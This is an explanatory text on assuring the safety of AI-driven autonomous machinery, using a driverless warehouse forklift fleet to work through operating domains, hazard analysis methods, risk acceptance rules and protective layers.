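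*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits of the domain may not match the limits of a learned component's training data. For example, a worker carrying a large sheet of reflective foil meets every condition in the warehouse table, but the detector's training data may contain nothing similar.

### Domains derived from data

Experts usually define the domain early in development. They can easily state many limits but may struggle to describe how conditions combine, especially when those conditions depend on something as complex as the weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at the German Aerospace Center that derives the domain from recorded conditions instead.

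Each recorded condition is a point, defined for example by a light level and a speed. Any new condition *x* gets a score for its closeness to each recorded point, from 1 at the point itself down towards 0 far away. The method combines the scores α₁ to α_N as follows:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

If two recorded points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the domain if its combined score meets or exceeds a threshold. Isolated points have less reach than points in well-covered regions. If the developers know that certain conditions are outside the domain, the method reduces the reach of nearby points until those conditions' scores are low enough.

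Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. They had about 622,000 recorded states for the vertical component and 386,000 for the horizontal one. The true domain was already known, so they could check the results on a million test conditions. They set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of new conditions like those recorded.

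More than 99% of the conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. Accepting every test condition would have achieved only 79% for the vertical component and 74% for the horizontal one. However, the method recognised only 59% of the conditions that belonged for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one. The recordings did not cover large parts of the true domain, and the 10% limit applied only to conditions like the recorded ones. With errors of this kind, the forklifts would often stop needlessly but would rarely be wrongly assured that they were inside the domain.

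A simpler approach is to draw the tightest boundary without dents around all the recorded points, like a rubber band. If the forklifts had records from noon and midnight but none from dusk, this boundary would still include the light levels of dusk. In a test with the vertical component, Christensen and colleagues excluded a region and checked held-out points from it. The rubber-band boundary wrongly accepted 54.7% of them. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers gave it examples of excluded conditions.

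The new method identifies the conditions for which data are plentiful, which may not be the conditions in which the machine is safe. If warehouse staff break the rule on overhanging loads every day, the recordings will include those loads, and so will the derived domain. An expert who knows how the scanner works would exclude them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer the method as a supplement to expert knowledge. They have not tested what happens if conditions change between development and use.

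Comparing an expert's domain with one derived from recordings is probably more useful than using either alone. If a condition appears only in the recordings, either the site is breaking its rules or the expert forgot something. The safety claim still lacks data for conditions that appear only in the expert's version.

### General-purpose systems and open-ended instructions

Khlaaf proposes operating domains for general-purpose AI models too, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Her domains cover the application, the people involved, the components and interfaces through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. These categories can help an assessor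 search for risks, but most of them are much harder than limits on rain or speed to turn into boundaries that a system could detect in use.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes what an AI agent or robot is permitted to do in the definition of its operating domain. For example, a robot may be physically able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital forbids it. Under this proposal, crossing at that hour would take the robot outside its domain, and any guarantee about its behaviour would lapse, however capable it is.

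When a robot accepts any instruction in ordinary language, its task is open-ended. *ARGOS* (2026) refers to an "effectively infinite operational design domain". Sinha, Dixit and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) that switching off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance, and that a robot should not hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. The usual standard for industrial robots does not help in a home either, because its 2025 edition excludes consumer products for domestic use (*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026).

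Familiar objects can also combine in unfamiliar ways. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot could recognise both objects, avoid touching the pitcher and still drag it off the table. Stopping may not help if the robot notices the problem too late or is already carrying something hot. Tsai and colleagues therefore want stated protections, such as never spilling a hot drink on anyone, to hold even in situations the developers did not foresee.

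*ARGOS* tries to handle open-ended tasks by generating safety requirements from each instruction. Another approach is to have a second model check each planned action. In *HazardArena* (2026), two models that judged both images and text caught 87% and 83% of unsafe scenes but refused 15% and 14% of safe ones. A checker that misses at least one unsafe scene in eight cannot replace a stated domain. The warehouse can avoid most of this difficulty by limiting the forklifts to a fixed list of commands, but a household robot with the same restriction would be much less useful.

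## Finding what could go wrong

An operating domain lists conditions but not the ways people could get hurt in them. Analysts often start looking for these with structured brainstorms and checklists. The University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards*, part of an online guide, describes these methods as suitable mainly for closed environments where a robot takes over a well-understood human task. Open environments need more guidance, and the forklifts' warehouse is one because lorry drivers walk in and out all day.

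Three more systematic searches can be compared by applying each to the same manoeuvre. A forklift with a full pallet comes down an aisle, slows to 1 metre per second, turns right around the last rack and enters the dock. The rack blocks its view until it is well into the turn, and a worker may be bending over a pallet just round the corner.

### Scenario, surroundings and decision

In the second stage of the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues write each hazardous scenario in three parts: what the machine is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the machine's decision. For example, the forklift is turning towards the dock, a worker is in its path, and the forklift continues at the same speed.

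The analysts start from the operating domain and the list of scenarios, and break each scenario into steps. Some steps are yes-or-no questions that the machine has to answer, such as whether anyone is in the path of the turn. Others are decisions. For each decision, the analysts combine every option with the true state of the surroundings and with what the machine's software has registered. One yes-or-no question and four options (carry on, slow down, go round, stop) give 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 rows, including these:

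| Person in the path | Software registers a person | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Carry on | Collision |
| Yes | No | Carry on | Collision |
| Yes | No | Slow down | Collision at lower speed |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | No collision, but the forklift blocks the dock lane |
| No | Yes | Stop | Needless stop; a truck behind may run into the forklift |
| No | No | Carry on | Safe |

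The first two rows produce the same hazardous scenario. Hawkins and colleagues leave what the software detected out of the final wording, since it is only a possible cause of the wrong decision. The Tempe crash supports this choice, because Uber's software detected the emergency but still suppressed braking. Analysts looking only for missed pedestrians would have overlooked the problem.

The result is a list of hazardous scenarios, each with a likely severity. The search is useful for finding harm caused by needless caution, which is easy to overlook when the focus is on collisions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that wrongly detects a cyclist at a roundabout, stops, and is hit from behind.

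The main drawback is the number of rows. If the analysts also distinguish wet floors from dry ones, loaded forklifts from empty ones, and bending people from standing ones, the 16 rows for a single decision become 128. The rows also leave out timing, so a decision to stop that comes half a second too late can look safe.

### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, so it also covers accidents in which no component fails, according to Leveson's *STPA Handbook*. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. At the warehouse, a computer on each forklift commands its motor, steering and brakes. A fleet controller gives that computer its route and right of way, and a dock supervisor can pause the whole fleet. The diagram also shows the feedback that the computer, the fleet controller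 and the supervisor each receive.

The analysts then go through every command and look for four kinds of inadequate control, which Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, set out. For the command to brake during the turn, they might find these:

- Withheld: the computer does not brake although a worker is in the path.
- Given when it is unsafe: the forklift brakes hard in mid-turn and the load topples towards someone walking beside it.
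- Mistimed: braking starts only after the forks have swung across the dock lane.
- Stopped too soon or applied too long: the computer releases the brakes when the worker bends out of the camera's view, although he is still in front of the forklift.

Next, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. Suppose the fleet controller treats any forklift that has stood still for ten seconds as stuck, and orders it to resume. That order could override the onboard computer when it has stopped the forklift for a person. Both computers would be following their specifications, so the analysts wouldn't find this conflict by looking for broken parts. They would probably miss it in the SACE table too if they treated the forklift as a single decision-maker.

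The diagram includes people, so the analysts can examine the supervisor's use of the pause button in the same way. For instance, she might end the pause before a technician has left the aisle. The analysis produces a list of unsafe commands and their possible causes, from which engineers can derive requirements.

Drawing the diagram takes considerable knowledge, and the forklift maker, the fleet software supplier and the warehouse may each have only part of it. An analyst using STPA can also identify "the detector does not report the worker" as a cause without learning which workers the detector is likely to miss.

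### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 requires a search for weaknesses in the system and the circumstances that expose them. Analysts can start from a known weakness and look for circumstances that expose it, or start from a circumstance in the operating domain and work out how it affects the sensors, the learned component and the planning software.

When the forklift turns the corner out of a dim aisle, daylight from the dock doors suddenly hits its camera. If the camera takes half a second to adjust, the forklift travels half a metre with washed-out images. The weakness is the camera's slow adjustment, and the triggering condition is the jump in brightness.

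The worker bending over a pallet is a worse case because both devices miss him. The detector's training images contained few people in that posture, and the pallet hides his legs from the laser scanner, which measures only near the floor. Analysts using the other two methods could easily stop at "not registered" and assume that the scanner would detect anyone the camera missed.

The analysis produces a list of weaknesses, each paired with a condition that somebody can test or remove. *AV-SLAF*, a framework for autonomous vehicles, combines STPA with a tree of causes inside the vehicle's software, and a case study on autonomous port vehicles produced 84 such pairs. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) sort the conditions in a scenario by their role in the causal chain. For the turn, this might mean separating the open door that lets in the light, the washed-out image, and the presence of the worker,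 without whom the bad image would hurt nobody. The warehouse could act on any of these three conditions.

The search requires trials and access to the maker's knowledge of the sensors and training data, because nobody can identify all of a trained model's weaknesses from its design. It starts from performance limits, so it would not find a loose cable or a pause that ended too early.

### Studies that compared methods

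Researchers have compared STPA mostly with two older techniques. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with each component, lists how it could fail and traces how each failure would affect the system as a whole.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups had to identify safety requirements for the software controllers of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used every technique once, on a different system each time. The students had two hours of training in each technique and two hours for each analysis.

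| Technique | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23% longer, so they found only about 10% more per minute. The groups using STPA also nearly ran out of time, so they might have found more without the limit.

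This evidence is weak because there were only three group analyses per technique and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The shares in the first column also add up to exactly 100%, so either no two techniques led to the same requirement, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted such requirements more than once. In both cases, the column measures how much each technique produced compared with the others and cannot show how many requirements every group missed.

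Sulaman and colleagues got a less favourable result for STPA. They applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes, and got results similar to those of an earlier STPA analysis of the same system. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems in 2014, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that traditional methods had missed.

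Neither the experiment nor the collision-avoidance study included SACE or the search for triggering conditions. The case for combining the three searches at the warehouse is therefore based on worked examples such as the turn, which give no reason to expect a particular gain. If time is short, I would begin with STPA because the fleet has several controllers, then search for triggering conditions wherever a cause involves the detector.

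### Hazards outside the main task

All three searches begin with something the machine is supposed to do. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) points out that design engineers often overlook interactions unrelated to the task. A robot waiter has to deal with customers and tables, but it may also meet a hole in the floor, a child who isn't ordering, or a guide dog, all of which a human waiter would handle even if nobody had listed them.

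Their method starts from the surroundings. Analysts go through a set of guide-words for kinds of environmental features, and consider for each kind how the machine might interact with it and whether the interaction could be dangerous. At the corner, this could bring up several people and machines that have no part in moving the pallet:

- A lorry driver walks in through the dock to ask for a signature and has never seen a driverless forklift.
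- A technician kneels in front of a stopped forklift to clean its scanner, and the fleet controller sends it a new job.
- A colleague on an ordinary forklift comes round the corner the other way, expecting the driverless one to give way as a human driver would.

Foreseeable misuse needs a separate search because the people involved may know the machine well. Larwood and colleagues examine each interaction between a person and an AI system under the headings of use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The analyst considers whether people will use the system's output as the designer intended. Pickers who have learned to expect the forklifts to stop might start stepping out in front of them to save a few seconds. Each time they do, the detector has to detect them, and it will eventually miss someone.

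Disuse can be just as dangerous. Larwood and colleagues describe an invented air traffic controller who keeps getting recommendations he can't understand and begins to ignore the system altogether. Workers may well treat a safeguard the same way if it keeps interrupting them. Suppose each forklift makes one needless stop an hour, and a worker needs a minute to restart it. That makes 120,000 needless stops a year, or two for every encounter with a person, and takes up 2,000 hours of workers' time. Sooner or later somebody will restart forklifts without looking, or tape over a sensor that seems to cause the stops.

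An analyst can find this hazard with STPA by including the worker in the control diagram and treating "restart" as a command that is unsafe if a person is still in the path. The remedy may be to reduce false alarms or move the restart button to a place with a clear view of the corner. A sign forbidding tape would not remove the 2,000 hours of extra work.

### Judging whether the search was thorough

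Hawkins and colleagues recommend that a suitably qualified person independently review the list of hazardous scenarios, or that analysts do further work, such as simulations, to confirm it or find problems. But a reviewer who reads the finished list may start to think the same way as the team that wrote it. A stronger check is to have a second team search for hazardous scenarios without seeing the first team's results.

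The overlap between the teams gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose team A finds 40 hazardous scenarios and team B finds 30, of which 20 are also on A's list. Team B has found half of A's scenarios. If it has found half of all scenarios, its 30 imply a total of 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 scenarios, so about 10 would be missing. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every scenario was equally easy to find. In practice, some scenarios are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to spot, so the teams' lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The number missing is probably higher than 10.

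The assessor can check the list of hazards against incident data, which don't depend on anyone's imagination. This could mean collecting, say, 20 reports of accidents and near misses from other warehouses and counting how many the list already covers. If it misses two, what they have in common matters more than their number; perhaps both happened during cleaning. However, staff may not report near misses at all.

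The assessor can also look at how quickly the number of new scenarios falls from one workshop to the next. If four workshops produce 24, 12, 6 and 3 new scenarios, and the halving continues, only about three more would follow. But the team may be running out of ideas while the warehouse still has hazards they haven't identified. If the night supervisor joins the fifth workshop and adds eight scenarios in an hour, the earlier numbers fell because of who was attending.

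None of these checks can prove that the list is complete. Such a proof is sometimes possible in a closed system. For example, two on/off switches have four combinations, and an analyst can examine them all. The 16 rows for the turn are complete in this sense, but only for one question and four options. To prove that no other question matters, the analyst would need a list of everything that could ever appear at the corner, which nobody has.

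Harper and Caleb-Solly tried to get round this by classifying features according to how they would appear to the robot's sensors, for example as points or lines. They reasoned that the robot's own boundary is the only one available in an unbounded environment. They acknowledge that there is no proof their original guide-words are complete, and have looked to formal classification schemes for a better basis. Even a perfect scheme would cover only categories, so an analyst could consider "moving objects" and still not think of a roll of wrapping film rolling off a pallet.

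An incomplete list also affects any calculation based on it. If the assessor adds up the risks of 50 scenarios and there are 60, the total is too low by an unknown amount. The warehouse's operators also can't rely on the forklifts to recognise hazards the analysts missed. The National Academies warn that detecting novelty is never perfect. A trained model learns to represent the features it needed in training, so it may not register a new object that differs in other ways.

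Marea de Koning, who studies the safety of autonomous off-road machinery, says in Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024) that it is "practically impossible" to anticipate every way a hazard can emerge. That doesn't excuse a poor search. Harper and Caleb-Solly base their approach on the duty in UK law to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". They read this to mean that a developer who missed a hazard that a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified cannot claim to have found all the foreseeable ones. An assessor can apply this standard without proof that every hazard has been found.

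### Causal models of the surroundings

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the machine and its environment for making more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. A causal model is a diagram of variables and arrows, with a rule for how each variable depends on those that point to it. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) contrasts causal models with models that only predict. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but safety engineers also need to know what would happen if visibility itself changed.

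The difference matters if the warehouse is considering blinds for the dock doors. Suppose half of the 1,200 encounters a year at the dock happen in the morning and half in the late afternoon, when the sun is low. The detector misses 1.05% of people in the morning and 4.05% in the afternoon, which gives the same 30.6 misses a year as before. Low sun seems to cause the extra afternoon misses.

But most lorries arrive in the afternoon, and people then spend more time bending over pallets. Suppose the detector misses 0.05% of standing people and 5.05% of bending people, whatever the light. If 20% of people are bending in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, the miss rates come out exactly the same:

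morning: 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 5.05% = 1.05%

afternoon: 0.2 × 0.05% + 0.8 × 5.05% = 4.05%

In this case blinds would prevent no misses, but raising the pallets so nobody has to bend would reduce misses from 30.6 a year to 0.6. A model that predicts misses from the time of day would be equally accurate under both explanations. To build a causal model, the analysts have to state which explanation they believe, and they can then test it by comparing misses of bending workers in bright and dull light.

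*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) develops the idea into a formal method that combines causal links with probabilities and stated limits, and illustrates it with driving examples. For hydrogen-powered trains, Riccardi, Compare and colleagues propose using STPA to identify hazardous scenarios and a causal model to help experts understand and evaluate the risks. That division of work seems sensible for the forklifts too. Such a model can also remain useful after the search. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed live observations into a network built from their hazard analysis of the self-parking car, to estimate how well the car's object detection is likely to perform and how uncertain that estimate is.

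The diagram makes the analysis more complete, but only for the variables someone has included. Analysts can follow every path between those variables from a condition to an injury and check that some requirement blocks it, which is hard to do with a loose list of scenarios. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), which uses a car on an obstructed track as its example, treats the environment as static and as the only source of variation in what the car does. These assumptions simplify the analysis, but at the warehouse they would leave out worn brakes and people walking around.

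## Deciding what risk is acceptable and what benefit counts

A list of hazardous scenarios does not show which ones need more protection, or how much. Machinery engineers usually begin with a rough estimate of each risk. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain the method in ISO 13849-1, the standard for machine controls. For each safety function, the engineer answers three questions as if that function did not exist:

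- Severity: would the injury normally heal, or would it be permanent or fatal?
- Exposure: how often and for how long are people in danger? More than once every 15 minutes counts as frequent. Anything less counts as seldom, provided people are in danger for no more than a twentieth of the operating time.
- Avoidance: could a person get out of the way under some conditions, or hardly ever?

The answers determine the required performance level, which ranges from "a" (lowest) to "e" (highest). If the injury could be permanent or fatal, the level is c when the other two answers are both favourable, d when only one is, and e when neither is. For injuries that heal, each result is two levels lower. Hauke and colleagues work through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine, which needs level e because its operator constantly reaches under a fast blade that can amputate a hand.

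A forklift can kill, but each one meets a person only once every two hours, usually for a few seconds, so exposure counts as seldom. The 2023 edition of the standard gives more guidance on judging whether a person can avoid the danger, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's association of accident insurers. Avoidance is hardly possible if the danger arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or the person cannot perceive it. A worker bending over a pallet behind the last rack cannot see the forklift coming, so the stopping function needs performance level d.

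If the assessor treats the whole fleet as one machine, the required level rises to e, although the danger to the worker is the same. This is because with all 20 forklifts running, somebody has an encounter every six minutes, which counts as frequent. The assessor therefore has to state what counts as the machine before using this method.

Engineers may lower the level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, but since 2023 they have had to justify this in writing. Hauke and colleagues warn against going below the level of comparable machines just because those machines have few accidents, since their safeguards may be preventing them.

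### Failure-rate bands and the learned component

Each performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column shows the upper limit of each range multiplied by the fleet's 120,000 machine hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit for the fleet, per year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.36 |
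| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.012 |

Safety integrity levels use similar bands. Level 3 has the same range as performance level e, and level 4 is ten times stricter. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, compares these rates with the typical accuracy target of 80–99% for AI models and concludes that the models fall short.

The gap between a classifier's failure rate and the required limit can be measured only after converting the units. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable where the limit is once in 10⁹ images. Integrity levels, however, count failures per hour or per use. At ten images a second, 10⁸ images take about 2,800 hours, so a limit of one failure in 10⁹ hours would be 360,000 times stricter than the classifier's rate. On the other hand,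 one misclassified image may not matter if the machine detects the same person in the next ten.

Even with the right units, a band suits a relay better than a trained model. Relay contacts wear out at unpredictable times, so failures per hour describe the relay fairly well. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. Its probability of failure depends on which inputs occur:

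P(failure) = sum over all inputs *x* of **1**(*x*) × P(*x*)

Here **1**(*x*) is 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and P(*x*) is how often *x* occurs.

The forklifts' detector misses 60 people in 120,000 hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too high even for level a. If the fleet worked the same hours in a warehouse with 600 encounters a year, the detector's miss rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, within the band for level b. Adding a second copy of the detector would not help, because both copies would miss the same people in the same images.

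Developers of ordinary safety software use more rigorous development techniques for higher integrity levels, as Khlaaf explains. They do not usually prove a failure rate. Those development techniques are hard to apply to a trained model. Ladkin writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 machinery standard has no specific requirements for AI.

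*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an ISO and IEC technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Classes II and III. The warehouse can therefore require level d for the scanner, wiring and brakes, but the detector needs a separate requirement based on encounters with people.

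### Four rules for accepting risk

The same technical report defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. Nolte and colleagues cite a definition in ISO 26262 that refers to "valid societal or moral concepts", but neither definition includes a numerical limit the warehouse manager could use.

Suppose the manager's acceptance criterion is that the fleet may strike at most one person per million machine hours. At 120,000 hours a year, that is 0.12 people a year, or 1.2 in ten years. The driverless fleet would replace ten human-driven forklifts, which on average struck one person on foot and injured one driver every ten years. These figures are invented too. Four common rules lead to different assessments of the criterion.

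The first rule is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In UK law this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a gate at the dock corner costs £20,000 and would prevent 0.5 strikes over its ten-year life. That is £40,000 per strike prevented, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate when a strike can kill. Rebuilding the dock for £5 million to prevent the same 0.5 strikes probably would be. Under this rule the fleet fails without the gate, even if it meets the criterion.

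French railway engineers use the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar requirement for a satellite wildfire-alert system, which may raise no more false alarms than the current service's average of 52 a month. The forklifts meet the rule, with 1.2 people hurt in ten years instead of two. The rule is easy to satisfy when the existing system is poor.

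A fixed limit on individual risk protects each person, whatever the total risk across the workforce. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year as the limit for workers. If one strike in ten is fatal, the criterion allows 0.012 deaths a year. Spread evenly over 100 workers, that is a risk of about 1 in 8,300 each. But about half of the detector's misses happen at the dock. If half of the strikes also happen there, and only five people work there, each has a 1 in 833 chance of death a year, which is over the limit.

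The last rule requires fewer harms overall than if people did the job. Robotaxi companies appeal to it when they cite evidence that their cars crash less often than human drivers do. For the forklifts, this rule gives the same answer as the French principle because the existing drivers are human. If the warehouse were replacing older driverless forklifts, the new fleet could be safer than human drivers but less safe than the machines it replaced.

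### Injuries avoided and other benefits

Rejecting a machine also carries risk, because the human-operated alternative already injures people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 614 deaths in forklift incidents from 2011 to 2017, or about 88 a year, and more than 7,000 injuries a year that kept someone off work. The figures include drivers and people on foot.

Turning the counts into a rate requires the number of hours that American forklifts work. Assuming one billion hours a year gives at least seven such injuries per million hours, and assuming two billion gives at least 3.5. The manager's criterion of one per million hours is lower than either rate, even though it counts every person struck, including those who are only bruised. But it leaves out injuries to technicians, so the comparison somewhat favours the driverless fleet.

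The assessor should list what could go right as carefully as what could go wrong:

- Injuries avoided. Nobody can be hurt driving a forklift that has no driver. This prevents one injury every ten years at the warehouse.
- Workers moved away from danger. The driver of a mining truck can work from a control room, away from rockfalls and collisions in the pit.
- Tasks made possible. Habli and colleagues describe a robot that helps people with long-term conditions to dress at home, which could make them more independent.

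Each benefit needs evidence and a comparison with what would otherwise happen. If technicians who clear jams suffer 0.3 injuries in ten years, the driverless fleet's total rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The alternative may also be better than today's practice. Suppose speed limiters on the human-driven forklifts would cut the number of people hurt in ten years from two to one. The driverless fleet would then be safer than the current forklifts but more dangerous than the same forklifts with limiters. A manager who could easily fit limiters should compare the driverless fleet with forklifts that have them.

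### Who bears the risk

At the criterion, the number of people hurt in ten years falls from two to 1.2 because drivers are safer, but the number struck on foot rises from one to 1.2. A picker on foot could reasonably object that the lower total does not benefit her.

Someone who judges safety by total harm can reply that keeping the old forklifts also harms their drivers. A rule against ever harming anyone new would block many good safety measures. Airbags have killed people who would have survived without them, but they have saved far more. This argument is strongest when the people at risk also benefit, as most car occupants do. It is weaker for a lorry driver who enters the warehouse for five minutes and gains nothing from cheaper pallet handling.

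The BIG argument, developed at the University of York, addresses what risk is acceptable and what benefit counts. BIG stands for balanced (it weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns), integrated (it connects the ethical and technical arguments) and grounded (it builds on established safety practice). Its central ethical claim is that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected.

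Habli and colleagues support this claim in two ways. First, they examine separately whether the system brings benefits, avoids unjustified harm and respects people's autonomy. Then they consider all of these together and require a justification for every trade-off. No group may bear only risk and receive no benefit, and the system must not entrench existing inequalities. Applied to the warehouse, this might give the following:

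| Group | Benefit | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cheaper pallet handling | Cost of the fleet |
| Former drivers | No more driving injuries | Possible loss of their jobs |
| Dock workers | Few direct benefits | About half of the strikes; walking only on marked paths |
| Visiting lorry drivers | None | Risk of being struck; waiting for an escort |

The last row shows the kind of combination that Habli and colleagues want to eliminate. The warehouse could eliminate it by sending someone out to the lorry with the paperwork, so the driver never has to enter. For the dock workers, the gate would reduce the expected number of strikes in ten years from 1.2 to 0.7. People on foot would then be safer than they were with the human-driven forklifts. If all the prevented strikes would have been at the dock, each dock worker's chance of death would fall to about 1 in 5,000 a year.

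Totals can also hide preventable harms. In the Tempe case, a lower average crash rate for Uber's fleet would not have justified switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. It is sensible to treat the risk criterion as a maximum and keep taking reasonable precautions even when the risk is below it.

The BIG argument has no formula for deciding what is equitable. Habli and colleagues suggest reflective equilibrium, a method from John Rawls's work on justice in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. They acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about the dock workers even with the same figures. But both would have to say who bears the risk, which they could leave out if they reported only a total.

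### Hours, encounters or pallets

The acceptance criterion counts people struck per machine hour, but it could instead count them per encounter with a person or per pallet moved. Suppose the old forklifts worked 60,000 hours a year, half as many as the new ones, because they were faster. They had 40,000 encounters with people, and each fleet moves 1.8 million pallets a year.

| Fleet | People struck a year | Per million hours | Per million encounters | Per million pallets |
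|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 0.10 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.056 |
| Driverless, at the criterion | 0.12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.067 |

The driverless fleet is safer per hour and per encounter but more dangerous per pallet. The warehouse has a fixed number of pallets to move, so the per-pallet figure in the last column best shows how replacing one fleet with the other would affect people on foot. With the gate, the driverless fleet would be better in every column.

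Per-hour rates are also easy to lower without making anyone safer. If the forklifts ran an extra 30,000 hours a year in an empty building, their rate of striking people would fall from 1 to 0.8 per million hours, but they would strike just as many people.

A limit per encounter avoids this trick, but it allows more people to be struck as encounters increase. The criterion is equivalent to one strike in 500,000 encounters. If encounters doubled, a per-encounter limit would allow 0.24 people to be struck a year, while the hourly limit would still allow 0.12. The hourly limit therefore protects people better when the site gets busier, but engineers need the per-encounter figure to set requirements for the detector.

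Pai makes a similar conversion for a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs at airports. The limit for failures caused by missed signs is 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes an average of two signs per flight, so the detector may miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs. This limit depends on the assumed number of signs, just as the forklifts' figure of one in 500,000 holds only while the fleet has 60,000 encounters a year. The manager should therefore write the yearly limit, the hours and the expected encounters into the criterion before anyone sees the test results.

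## Checking the safeguards and the people who supervise

The warehouse's acceptance criterion allows the fleet to strike 0.12 people a year, or about one every eight years. The person detector cannot meet this alone, because it misses 60 people a year. Even if nine out of ten of them notice the forklift and get clear, the fleet would strike six people a year, 50 times the limit. Other protective layers, meaning safeguards that can prevent harm when another part of the machine is wrong, have to prevent nearly all of those strikes. The assessor needs to know how each layer works, what defeats it, and whether the same circumstance could defeat two of them.

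### Separation, speed and a second sensor

Separation keeps people away from the machine, so it doesn't depend on a sensor recognising them. It fails when people get past the barrier, for example when somebody props the gate open on a hot day or a technician climbs in to clear a jam. The assessor should count how often people need to cross the barrier, because a picker who has to open a gate 40 times a shift will soon leave it open.

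A speed limit gives the other safeguards more time. Suppose a forklift needs half a second to respond and then loses 1 metre per second of speed every second, which is gentle enough to keep the load on the forks. At speed *v*, in metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is:

stopping distance = 0.5 × *v* + *v*² ÷ 2

The forklift therefore needs 3 metres to stop at the aisle limit of 2 metres per second, and 1 metre at the dock limit of 1 metre per second. Halving the speed also cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. If loose wrapping film on the floor halves the braking, the stopping distance in the aisle grows from 3 metres to 5. The operating domain excludes loose film, but that helps only if somebody removes the film or the forklift can detect it. Speed limits also fail when a manager raises them to clear a backlog, so the assessor should check who can change the setting.

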